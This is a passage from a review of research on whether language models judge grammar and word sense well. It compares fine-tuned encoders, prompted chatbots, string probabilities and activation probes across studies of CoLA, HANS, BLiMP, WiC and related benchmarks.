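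The results were much less consistent on classification. In one task, the model had to judge whether a text was written for elementary, intermediate or advanced readers, levels that differ mostly in the complexity of their language. It scored 20.6, while an older encoder trained by another method scored 40.7. Clavié and colleagues didn't test prompts with examples, so the study shows only that an encoder can follow instructions, with uneven success.

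When fine-tuned on MNLI, ModernBERT scored 90.8 with the usual classification layer, and a modified version that answered by filling in a word scored 91.0. How a fine-tuned model gives its answer seems to make almost no difference once there is plenty of training data.

### Pretraining data

Clavié and colleagues also repeated their instruction training with two other encoders of roughly the same size. One was the larger RoBERTa, from 2019. The other, GTE, has an up-to-date design like ModernBERT's but was pretrained on less varied text. On MMLU, RoBERTa scored 33.1, GTE 36.7 and ModernBERT 43.1. On a medical task, recognising sentences that report a bad reaction to a drug, the scores were 16.2, 20.3 and 53.3.

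Updating the design helped a little, and the step from GTE to ModernBERT helped much more. Clavié and colleagues infer that large and varied pretraining data is the main requirement for following instructions. This inference rests on only three models, and GTE and ModernBERT may differ in ways other than their pretraining data. Still, RoBERTa is almost as good as ModernBERT when both have a classification layer and a full training set. A weakness in pretraining can therefore stay hidden under fine-tuning and show up under prompting, so the result of comparing the two methods may depend on which model the researcher picks.

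Pretraining affects fine-tuned grammar judgments too. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned several older encoders alongside their own. On CoLA, the larger BERT had an MCC of 56.2. The Ettin encoder of about the same size, which has a newer design and was trained on far more text, scored 71.3. The gap is 15 points, although the method, broad architecture, labels and approximate size are the same.

Many studies that compare a chatbot with "fine-tuned encoders" still use BERT or RoBERTa. A 15-point gap between two encoders is larger than most gaps between encoders and chatbots on CoLA, including GPT-4o's lead of almost 12 points over a BERT-based classifier on out-of-domain English sentences. A newer encoder might have closed that lead, or it might have improved only on in-domain sentences. GLUE's single score for CoLA doesn't show which.

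### One family of chatbots, prompted and fine-tuned

Some providers let researchers fine-tune their commercial chatbots, so the two methods can be compared on models much stronger than OPT. Borodach, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on jokes in *Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders*. Their models sorted sentences into absurdity, dark humour, irony, wordplay, social commentary and "no joke". The collection had 1,392 sentences, half of them ordinary, and they used 80% for training. Scores are macro-F1.

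| Model | Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no examples in the prompt | 50.5 |
| GPT-4 | a few examples in the prompt | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 85.2 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | fine-tuned | 85.7 |
| BERT, smaller | fine-tuned | 58.1 |

When GPT-4o is fine-tuned on the same training sentences as the encoders, it recognises kinds of humour as well as the best of the 17 encoders in the study, with no statistically significant difference between them. GPT-4 prompted with a few examples scores 26 points below RoBERTa, so comparing only those two would make encoders look better than decoders at this task.

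Someone who compared GPT-4 with BERT would have made the opposite mistake and concluded that a few examples in a prompt are as good as fine-tuning. BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture and about the same size, but they are almost 28 points apart here, a larger gap than the one between the prompted GPT-4 and the fine-tuned GPT-4o.

The size of the method's effect is less certain than it appears from the table. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models, so even this comparison changes the model as well as the method. The fine-tuned model also learned from about 1,100 sentences, while the prompt contained only a few. The test set had only about 140 sentences. The whole collection had 62 examples of social commentary, so about six were in the test set, yet macro-F1 gives that category as much weight as the 70 or so ordinary sentences. A couple of different answers would have moved the score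 by several points.

The most serious problem is that Borodach and colleagues took each category of joke from different websites. All of the dark jokes came from one page, and many of the absurd ones were about politics. The researchers removed telltale words such as "ironic", but a model trained on the collection can still learn each site's style and usual subjects. A prompted model has little opportunity to do this. Part of the 26-point gain therefore probably comes from learning to recognise the websites, and a fine-tuned model would lose that part on jokes from elsewhere.

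Even so, it is hard to argue after this that RoBERTa beats prompted GPT-4 because it is an encoder. Studies of other linguistic labels support this, since fine-tuned decoders have lately achieved the best scores for clause constructions, grammar concepts and discourse trees.

### When the prompt teaches more than training

So far the controlled evidence suggests that fine-tuning is at least as good as prompting when the model is the same. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found the opposite. In one condition they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google chatbot, on a set of documents, and in the other they put the same documents in its prompt. Then they asked it questions that the documents answered only indirectly.

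All the information was invented, so the model could not know it from pretraining. There were four main tests:

- **Celebrities.** The training sentences introduce fictional people in one order, such as a name followed by "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gives the description and asks for the name.
- **Comparisons.** The model learns that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and has to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".
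- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model has to conclude that all troff are yomp.
- **A hierarchy.** About 2,200 short articles describe 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties, in nonsense words. The test asks for reversed facts, for conclusions that combine several facts, and for inferences about categories that the articles barely mention.

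The celebrity test gave the clearest result. The model was right almost every time with the documents in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning on them, even though guessing among the four names would have scored 25%. Some other celebrities had appeared in training with the description before the name. The fine-tuned model had learned to produce those names after a description, and it tended to choose them whatever the description said.

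The reason lies in how a decoder is trained. When it trains on a sentence that gives a name and then a description, the loss rewards it for predicting the description from the name, but not the name from the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use both as it answers, in either order.

Prompting had a smaller lead over fine-tuning on the comparisons and a large one on the syllogisms. In the hierarchy, it did better on reversals and combined facts, but hardly better on the categories with little information. Fine-tuning got some of the hierarchy's reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer.

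The conditions were not quite equal. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model handled longer prompts poorly. This makes prompting's advantage more impressive, although the documents repeated many facts. The nonsense words also seem to have held prompting back, since the prompted model did much worse when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

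With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, however, prompting was worse than fine-tuning on some parts of the hierarchy, including the syllogisms. Similarly, Mosbach and colleagues found that prompting OPT hardly worked below 30 billion parameters. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from the strength of the models, because a method that depends on using a long prompt well will do poorly on a model that can't do so.

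But the two studies also test different abilities. In the HANS experiment, a model must already know English to decide whether "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". The 16 examples only show what sort of answer is wanted, though the model may instead learn a shallow rule about shared words from them. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the examples contain the facts that the questions are about, so a model that forgets them, or can retrieve them only in one order, cannot answer.

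So fine-tuning could be good at showing a model which judgment to make and still be bad at giving it facts to reason with. Most linguistic judgments are closer to HANS in this respect. A model trained on "Usually, any lion is majestic" doesn't need to recall that sentence, forwards or backwards, to judge another one.

One of Lampinen and colleagues' preliminary experiments falls in between. They invented a mathematical operation, a distorted version of taking a derivative, and gave the model worked examples of it. They then tested the model on new expressions, including combinations of rules that the examples had not covered. Prompting was generally better with few examples, but its performance stayed about the same as the number grew, while fine-tuning kept improving. This resembles the break-even pattern for classification and suggests that the number of examples matters as well as their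 content. Learning the grammar of an artificial language would be a closer analogue of acceptability judgment.

Fine-tuning's failures on invented facts were also avoidable. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the training documents in a prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test and better than prompting on many of the other tests. Evidently the weights could hold the information in a usable form, but training on one statement of each fact was not enough to put it there.

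A linguist who wants a chatbot to apply a newly proposed restriction on "any" can state the rule in the prompt, where the chatbot can use it while judging each sentence. If she instead fine-tunes the chatbot on the statement alone, it may learn to recite the rule but still accept sentences that break it. Fine-tuning on labelled sentences that follow or break the rule would probably work better, and a chatbot with the rule in its prompt could write a first draft of them.

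## Does a chatbot's answer show what the model knows about grammar?

ChatGPT scored much higher on CoLA after seeing a single example, so a prompted score can be far below what a model can do. If prompting often underestimates ability in this way, a low prompted score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability and may only reflect how the question was asked.

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether a chatbot's answers show what the model knows about grammar. In this debate, "knowing" grammar usually means only that the model contains information that separates well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones, regardless of what it writes when asked.

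### One pair of sentences, tested three ways

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the minimal pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". There are three ways to test a model on this pair.

**String probability** compares the probabilities the model gives the two sentences, without asking it a question. A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. Both sentences start with "Every child", so only the words after that affect the comparison. Suppose the model gives "has" a probability of 0.04 at that point and "have" 0.001, and gives "studied" the same probability after either. The good sentence is then 40 times as probable as the bad one, so the model passes.

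**Metalinguistic prompting** means asking the model a question about a sentence. In a yes/no prompt, the researcher presents one sentence and asks whether it is good English. In a forced-choice prompt, the researcher presents both sentences and asks which is better. How the researcher reads the output can matter as much as how the prompt is worded. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the "has" sentence and 0.7 for the "have" sentence, and gives "No" the remaining probability each time. The written answer is "Yes" for both sentences, which is wrong for one of them, but comparing the two probabilities shows that the model ranked the pair correctly.

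**A probe** uses the model's internal activations. The researcher runs each sentence through the model and takes the vector $h$ at the last token, usually the full stop, from one of the layers. The probe turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researcher has already fitted the weights $w$ and the number $b$ on other sentences. If the "has" sentence scores 0.8 and the "have" sentence 0.3, the probe has classified both correctly, and it could have classified either one without the other.

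Researchers can also use a yes/no prompt to get a judgment on a single sentence, which they can't do with string probability because there is no agreed threshold separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Much of the dispute is about whether this limitation disqualifies string probability as a measure of what the model knows about grammar.

### A dispute over 80 sentences

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They tested 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked each model about each sentence ten times. The sentences covered eight constructions, including adjective order and nested clauses. They also asked 80 native speakers the same question, with ten speakers for each construction.

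The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered yes 74.7% of the time. None beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The newer GPT-3, text-davinci-003, answered yes to 89.1% of the questions and was right on 55.6%, so it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones.

The answers were also unstable. When a model judged the same sentence ten times, it gave the less common answer 1.84 times on average. Some of this variation probably comes from random sampling, which is normally part of the default settings that Dentella and colleagues used. But sampling doesn't explain the errors, because counting only each model's more common answer to a sentence raised accuracy on the grammatical sentences and lowered it on the ungrammatical ones.

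Dentella and colleagues argue that a person who has learned the past tense of "eat" accepts "I ate an apple" and rejects "I eated an apple" every time. Models don't get tired or distracted, so they should be at least as consistent. If they are neither accurate nor stable, the belief that they have human-like competence needs rethinking.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests both whether the model knows the grammatical contrast and whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. They wrote a partner for each of the 80 sentences, differing only in the construction at issue, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two. Accuracy was at or near 100% for every construction except nested clauses, where people had scored only 47.1%. The more probable a sentence was relative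 to its partner, the more likely people were to accept it, with correlations of about 0.7 for both versions of GPT-3.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had to press one of two keys, whereas the models wrote free text that Dentella and colleagues then sorted into yes and no. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the instructions that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except the older GPT-3. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were not in the original study, agreed with Dentella and colleagues' labels more often than people did.

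Both versions of GPT-3 still scored near chance with these instructions. This is probably the clearest evidence in the exchange that prompted answers understate a model's grammatical ability, because the same models had scored near 100% on minimal pairs.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that the new test only required models to rank two sentences, whereas people had judged sentences one at a time. If probability reflects grammaticality, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without comparing them in pairs.

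Ranking a sentence against a better version is easier than judging it alone, as someone reading "Gary still perhaps drives to work" would have to. This difference weakens the claim that models judge sentences as people do, but not the narrower claim that they learned these contrasts in pretraining, which is the claim at issue when a prompted chatbot does badly. It also doesn't affect GPT-4's result, because GPT-4 judged single sentences.

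### Why probability is not grammaticality

No probability threshold separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, because a sentence's probability also depends on its meaning. GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. The second is improbable because people on Earth rarely have reason to mention several moons.

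Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turned this idea into a simple model of how text comes about. A writer has a message $m$ and puts it into words either correctly ($g = 1$) or with an error ($g = 0$). The probability of a string $s$ adds up all the ways it could have arisen:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

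They then assume, among other things, that errors are rare and about equally likely whatever the message. For a grammatical sentence $s$ and a partner $s'$ that expresses the same message with one error, the sum reduces to

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m) \qquad\qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \varepsilon + \text{constant}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the small probability of an error. Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves only the cost of the error, which is why minimal pairs work.

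Suppose that the message about one moon has a probability of one in a billion, that the message about several moons is a thousand times rarer, and that an error makes a string 100 times less probable. "The moon emerge" then beats "The moons emerge" by a factor of ten, but it loses to its own partner, "The moon emerges", by a factor of 100. (The numbers are invented.)

No probability threshold could sort these three sentences correctly, and longer sentences are even harder to sort this way. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences, so their probabilities must eventually fall below that of any particular ungrammatical one.

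Hu and colleagues checked the prediction with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B on five English test collections. Accuracy on minimal pairs was about 80%. They then pooled the sentences and used AUC to measure how well probability separated good sentences from bad ones without the pairing. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC never rose above 0.75, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency.

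Leivada and colleagues were therefore right that no good threshold exists. But on this account, even a model with flawless grammar would lack one, so the lack of a threshold isn't evidence against the models' grammar. Their grammar could still be poor, since this test couldn't have shown whether it was good.

The two sides also disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Leivada and colleagues think people and models should take the same test. Hu and colleagues think a test should suit whatever is taking it, and point out that nobody would measure a squirrel's intelligence with a Rubik's cube. Language models are trained to assign probabilities to strings, so Hu and colleagues measure those probabilities.

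A badly chosen pair can still mislead. The obvious partner for "Usually, any lion is majestic" is "Usually, a lion is majestic", but a model might score the partner higher just because "a" is much more common than "any", even if the model is not sensitive to the restriction on "any". A better test would add "Any lion is majestic" and "A lion is majestic", which are both acceptable, and check whether the difference in score between "a" and "any" is larger with "usually".

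### From small models to large ones

Hu and Levy were the first to systematically compare string probability with prompting. They tested six models, from a Flan-T5 with 80 million weights to GPT-3.5, on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judging single sentences, and choosing the better sentence of a pair. Each task had three differently worded prompts. The grammar tasks used 735 minimal pairs from BLiMP and a similar collection called SyntaxGym.

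Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. Forced-choice prompts did better than questions about single sentences for every model that scored above chance. The prompted answers agreed less with the direct measurements as the task moved further from predicting the next word.

Hu and Levy compare this with the linguist's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction makes no sense for language models, because their output follows from their weights and extra time doesn't help them recover from a slip. On his view, any failure must be a failure of competence. Hu and Levy answer that a model may contain the relevant information and still fail to use it when a prompt asks a question about language. In an extreme case, a model trained on text without the word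 "grammatical" could learn the same grammar as any other model and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

The study is limited because its models are now old, its prompts had no examples, and Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4, for which OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities. Such restrictions are still a problem because researchers who can't get a commercial chatbot's token probabilities can only prompt it.

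In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the comparison with 21 open models of up to 405 billion weights, 1,048 sentence pairs and eight prompts. Prompting was less accurate than string probability in models below 70 billion weights, but more accurate in models of that size or larger. So prompting underestimates grammatical knowledge only in the smaller models, and most of today's chatbots are probably well above 70 billion weights.

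Their main question was whether a model that answers correctly is reporting its own probabilities, which they call introspection. For each sentence pair they computed two numbers per model. The direct preference is the difference in log-probability between the two sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(s_1) - \log P(s_2)$$

The prompted preference, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, is the same kind of difference between the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both presentation orders. If a model introspects, its prompted preferences should correlate with its direct preferences across pairs.

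A model's prompted answers can correlate with its own probabilities without introspection, because any two good models will agree that "Every child has studied" is the better sentence. Song and colleagues therefore also compared near-identical models, such as copies of one model trained from different random starting points. If model A's prompted preferences correlate at 0.20 with both its own probabilities and those of a near-identical model, the preferences reflect something the two models share. Introspection would produce a higher correlation with A's own probabilities.

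On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to make the test informative, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of nearly identical models, and the correlations never exceeded 0.25. The result was the same for questions about the next word instead of grammar, and for the largest models alone.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their null result can't rule out introspection in other models. Binder and colleagues had earlier reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could, but they didn't compare nearly identical models. Still, accurate answers combined with weak correlations suggest that a large model has two partly separate sources of grammatical information. If so, prompting a model is not a noisy way of measuring its string probabilities, and a poor score on one measure doesn't imply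 a poor score on the other.

### When forced choice beats probability

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a case involving stress where prompting is ahead by a wide margin. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Both are good English on their own, so the model has to take the question into account.

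Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stressed word in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 models with between 0.6 billion and 35 billion weights. String probability beat chance in all of them, so even the smallest had learned something about stress from written text. It also beat prompting in the small models. But in the larger Gemma 4 models, forced choice did much better than string probability, and the largest reached 95.3% with one of the two forced-choice prompts.

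Some of the larger models scored slightly above chance even without the context, so they could get a few answers from the sentences alone. This explains only a small part of the results.

Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom produce bold type or capitals unless the conversation already contains them. They are therefore unlikely to write any sentence with a word stressed this way, which makes two such sentences harder to compare. In a forced-choice prompt, the sentences are part of the input, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the model would be to write them. The model can also compare them side by side.

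If this is right, stranger markers should hurt string probability more than forced choice. In a second experiment, Pasternak replaced the markers with random punctuation, as in "Lucy only \$:#swam#:\$ yesterday". Accuracy generally fell, and it fell more for string probability, even after he accounted for its often higher starting scores. Forced choice significantly beat string probability in 12 of 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5 with the original markers.

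The prediction held, but the experiment doesn't establish which advantage of forced choice explains the result. Like forced choice, yes/no prompts put the sentence in the input, yet they did worst of all, scoring near chance with the random markers. The side-by-side comparison may therefore explain most of the result, though Pasternak acknowledges that his yes/no prompts may just have been poor.

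He also suggests that prompting may be closer to a test of comprehension, and string probability to a test of production, since a model has to both interpret its input and produce an output, and may use different information for each. If so, Song and colleagues' result is less damaging to prompting than it looks, because an answer can draw on real knowledge of language without being a report on the model's probabilities.

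### Better prompts

Yes/no prompts were Pasternak's weakest method, but they were often the strongest in an earlier study, *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024). That study compared nine methods on minimal pairs in English and Chinese, and yes/no prompting was one of two that stood out.

One method is to place the sentence in a template, after words such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", and measure the probability of the whole text. The other is to ask a yes/no question about each sentence and compare the probabilities of "Yes", after rescaling so that "Yes" and "No" add up to one. The table gives accuracy on BLiMP, where a majority vote of human judges scores 88.6%. "Instruct" marks a model trained further to follow instructions.

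| Model | String probability | Sentence in a template | Forced choice | Yes/no probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 79.6 | 84.4 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3-70B Instruct | 77.1 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.5 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 82.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2-57B | 80.4 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2-57B Instruct | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 86.8 |

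The template raised every model's score by 0.4 to 6.4 points. Using yes/no probabilities instead of string probability raised scores by up to 11.8 points, but lowered the basic Llama-3's score by 6 points. On the Chinese pairs, the template was the best method for every model, with gains of up to 2.5 points. In English, combining the template with yes/no probabilities put Qwen2 1.6 points above the human score.

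The scoring may explain why forced choice did so much worse here than in Pasternak's study. Ide and colleagues presented each pair in one random order and had the model pick A or B, so a model biased toward one letter lost points. Pasternak presented each pair in both orders and added up the results, which cancels that bias. The yes/no scores follow equivalent rules in the two studies, so the difference there must come from the prompts, the models or the task. A contrast that depends on context may well be hard to judge without seeing the alternative.

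These gains don't resolve Leivada and colleagues' objection, because both successful methods still compare two sentences. A model biased towards answering "Yes" can rank every pair correctly and still accept every ungrammatical sentence.

In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried supplying the grammar rule first, after noticing that chatbots could often describe a rule but then fail to apply it. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose between "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". "Ever" needs a word like "only" or "not" in the right position, and only the first sentence has one there. Sonnet lost this difference when it paraphrased the two sentences, and it chose the wrong one.

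In their method, a strong model writes a short explanation of the rule, which goes into the prompt before the forced-choice question. They tested it on the BLiMP constructions that had been hardest for GPT-4o, with two controls: an explanation of an irrelevant rule, and a small "textbook" containing the explanations for all the constructions.

| Model | Irrelevant rule | Textbook of rules | The relevant rule |
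|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1 | 61.3 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 77.8 | 90.2 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points higher when given the relevant grammar rule than when given an irrelevant one. Adding chain-of-thought prompting raised its score to 95.2%. On constructions with "ever" and similar words, its score rose from 73.3% with a plain prompt to 98.7% with help from the rule. Across the three languages in the study (English, Chinese and Russian), combining the rule with chain-of-thought prompting reduced the average gap between large and small models from 13.0 points to 5.8.

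Explanations written for beginners worked slightly better than expert ones. But a relevant rule could also lower accuracy. On verbs and their arguments, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 69.7% with the irrelevant rule to 46.7% with the relevant one.

In the textbook test, which put all the rules in the prompt, the models did little better than with an irrelevant rule, and GPT-3.5 did worse. This limits the method's usefulness, because someone has to know which rule a sentence might break before asking about it. That is realistic for a linguist studying one construction but not for someone checking a mixed corpus. The writer of each explanation also worked from sample pairs labelled good and bad. A high score with this help shows that the model can apply a rule, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned the rule in pretraining.

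### A probe trained on damaged sentences

A probe avoids this question by examining the model's internal representations rather than its answers. The traditional worry is that the probe may learn the task from its own training examples, in which case its success would be weak evidence of what the model knows. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, addressed this by keeping linguists' sentences out of the probe's training data.

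Wang and colleagues collected 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and old books and had a program damage a copy of each. The program inserted up to five random words, deleted up to five, or scrambled a run of five. For instance, "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his, Nelly?" They labeled the originals grammatical and the damaged copies ungrammatical. They then trained a probe to tell the two apart using the activations of a single layer, usually one near the middle of the model, and tested it on CoLA, BLiMP and SyntaxGym.

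The comparison covered six models with 1 to 9 billion weights. On CoLA, string probability had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.69, depending on the model, and the probe had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.82. On BLiMP's minimal pairs, string probability was right 75% to 80% of the time and the probe was right 80% to 88% of the time. The probe also beat few-shot prompting for every model on every collection.

Random damage is very different from the errors that linguists invent, so the probe could hardly have learned their rules from it. Yet it was 80% to 91% accurate on pairs testing "ever", "any" and similar words, compared with 67% to 72% for string probability. String probability was more accurate for all six models on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in.

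The probe doesn't seem to simply measure string probability either. Its scores correlated only weakly or moderately with string probability, and it was worse than string probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A measure of grammaticality should be poor at that, because both sentences are grammatical.

The method even worked in languages absent from its training data. With Gemma-2-9B, it achieved an AUC of 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for string probability. The model evidently represents ill-formed sentences in partly the same way across languages.

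Probing uses labelled examples, as fine-tuning does, but leaves the model's own weights unchanged, as prompting does. It needs no prompt explaining what "grammatical" means, and for a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the probe adds only 4,097 weights. In this case a program also supplied the labels, so people didn't have to. The main requirement is access to the model's activations, which most commercial chatbots don't provide.

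However, Wang and colleagues compared probes with prompting in small models without instruction training, where prompting works worst. Song and colleagues found that prompting overtakes string probability at around 70 billion weights, and it might overtake a probe as well.

The probe also falls short of a fine-tuned encoder. If the scores of good and bad sentences follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.80 on CoLA corresponds to an MCC of a little over 40, even with the best possible threshold. The larger BERT scored 60.5 in 2018. A researcher who wants the most accurate labels would still fine-tune, but the extra 20 points may come from CoLA's own training examples, which the probe was not trained on.

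## Do the test labels measure language or annotators' conventions?

Training on CoLA's labelled sentences can raise a model's score by making it better at recognising bad grammar, or by teaching it how the linguists who supplied the labels treat borderline sentences. A chatbot prompted without examples has no labels from which to learn those conventions. If much of the score depends on them, a fine-tuned encoder's lead over a chatbot is weak evidence that the encoder is better at judging language.

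The problem is clearest for word sense, because dictionaries disagree about where one meaning ends and the next begins.

### GPT-3's failure on WiC

With 32 labelled examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 49.4% on WiC's test pairs, where guessing gets 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the question, and none worked well. After fine-tuning on the full training set, the larger BERT scored 69.6%, and the best fine-tuned system of the time 76.1%. A prompted decoder with three times as many weights as GPT-3 did only slightly better than GPT-3, scoring 58.5% in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022).

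Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was weak on several tasks that involve comparing two sentences. They suggested that a decoder may do worse on such tasks because it processes text only from left to right.

An experiment with an encoder makes this explanation less likely. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, fine-tuned ALBERT, an encoder with 223 million weights, on 32 labelled examples of each SuperGLUE task. They rewrote each task as a fill-in-the-blank question, such as whether a word has the same meaning in both sentences, and also gave the model unlabelled examples. ALBERT averaged 74.0 across the eight tasks, ahead of GPT-3's 71.8, but scored 50.7% on WiC.

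ALBERT reads in both directions and was fine-tuned, yet it did no better than GPT-3 on WiC. BERT's main advantage over both was its 5,428 labelled pairs, so most of the 20-point gap between GPT-3 and BERT probably comes from the number of labels. Those labels could have taught BERT how to compare two uses of a word, or only how different two uses must be to be labelled as separate senses in WiC.

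### Listing the possible senses

In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two possibilities. They compared WiC with word sense disambiguation (WSD), an older task in which a system reads one sentence and picks a word's meaning from a dictionary's list. The list shows how finely to divide the word's meanings, whereas WiC leaves that to the model.

Their main example is "club". One sentence might be "She joined a tennis club last year" and the other "The club voted to increase its membership fees". The label is "true", because both clubs are organised groups of people. A chatbot may answer "false" because it distinguishes a place to play sport from a body that makes decisions. It has understood both sentences but drawn a finer distinction than the annotators did.

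Zhou and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on two new sets of pairs. The coarse set has 2,798 pairs for 20 nouns with clearly separate senses, such as "bank" for a riverside or a place that holds money. The fine set has 1,185 pairs built from WordNet, whose senses are often similar in meaning. The models judged each pair with and without a list of the word's possible senses. The table shows mean accuracy.

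| Pairs | Model writes out its reasoning | Senses not listed | Senses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | no | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| Coarse | yes | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Fine | no | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Fine | yes | 66.8% | 71.4% |

Listing the senses raised the average by 4 to 6 points. The largest Llama model rose from 85.5% to 93.9% on the coarse pairs without reasoning, but the smallest Mistral model fell from 73.0% to 61.5% when it reasoned with a list.

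The models also made errors more often on pairs whose senses match. With neither a list nor reasoning, they recognised 94.0% of the coarse pairs whose senses differ but only 55.8% of those whose senses match. With both, the figures were 95.4% and 73.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from matching pairs like the two clubs. A few hundred labelled pairs could correct this kind of error by showing the model how much two uses can differ and still count as the same sense.

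However, a list of senses also adds information about the word, as Zhou and colleagues concede. If a model's output had not reflected one meaning of "crane", the list would supply it. The 6-point gain on coarse pairs therefore can't all be due to clearer boundaries.

They also argue that comparing two sentences is hard in itself. The models chose the right coarse sense 92.7% of the time when they were asked about one sentence at a time and wrote out their reasoning, against 84.9% on pairs with the same list. But a pair requires two such choices, and if the errors were independent, both would be right about 86% of the time (0.927 × 0.927), close to the observed 84.9%.

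A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues had the models pick a sense for each sentence separately, and a program then checked whether the two senses matched. The smallest Mistral model rose from 61.5% to 82.3%, but the other five gained only about 1 point on average. Comparing the two senses seems to be a serious obstacle only for the weakest of these models.

### Reviewing the "errors"

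Zhou and colleagues also had annotators examine a sample of the model's answers that did not match the labels. The annotators first judged each pair themselves, then read the model's explanation. They decided that the model was right in 39 of 120 coarse cases and 76 of 140 fine ones. Only 19 of the fine cases came from misunderstanding a word.

These proportions give a rough idea of how much the labels could understate the models' accuracy. With reasoning, the models got about 29% to 33% of the fine pairs wrong, depending on whether they had a list. If 54% of those errors are defensible, their true accuracy would be 16 to 18 points higher, or around 85% to 87%. The same calculation adds 5 to 7 points on the coarse pairs.

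Both figures are probably too high. Nobody reviewed the answers that matched the labels, and some of those would presumably fail the same check. Fluent explanations may also have persuaded some annotators. Even so, if a fine-tuned model beat these chatbots by 10 points on the fine pairs, its whole lead might come from learning the annotators' boundaries. ChatGPT's mistakes on MRPC, where it accepted sentences with different numbers as paraphrases, may have a similar cause.

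### Correcting a word sense test

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected the labels in the standard English WSD test, which combines sentences from older competitions and labels words with WordNet senses. Maru and colleagues had already corrected the test and shortened it to 4,917 items in 2022.

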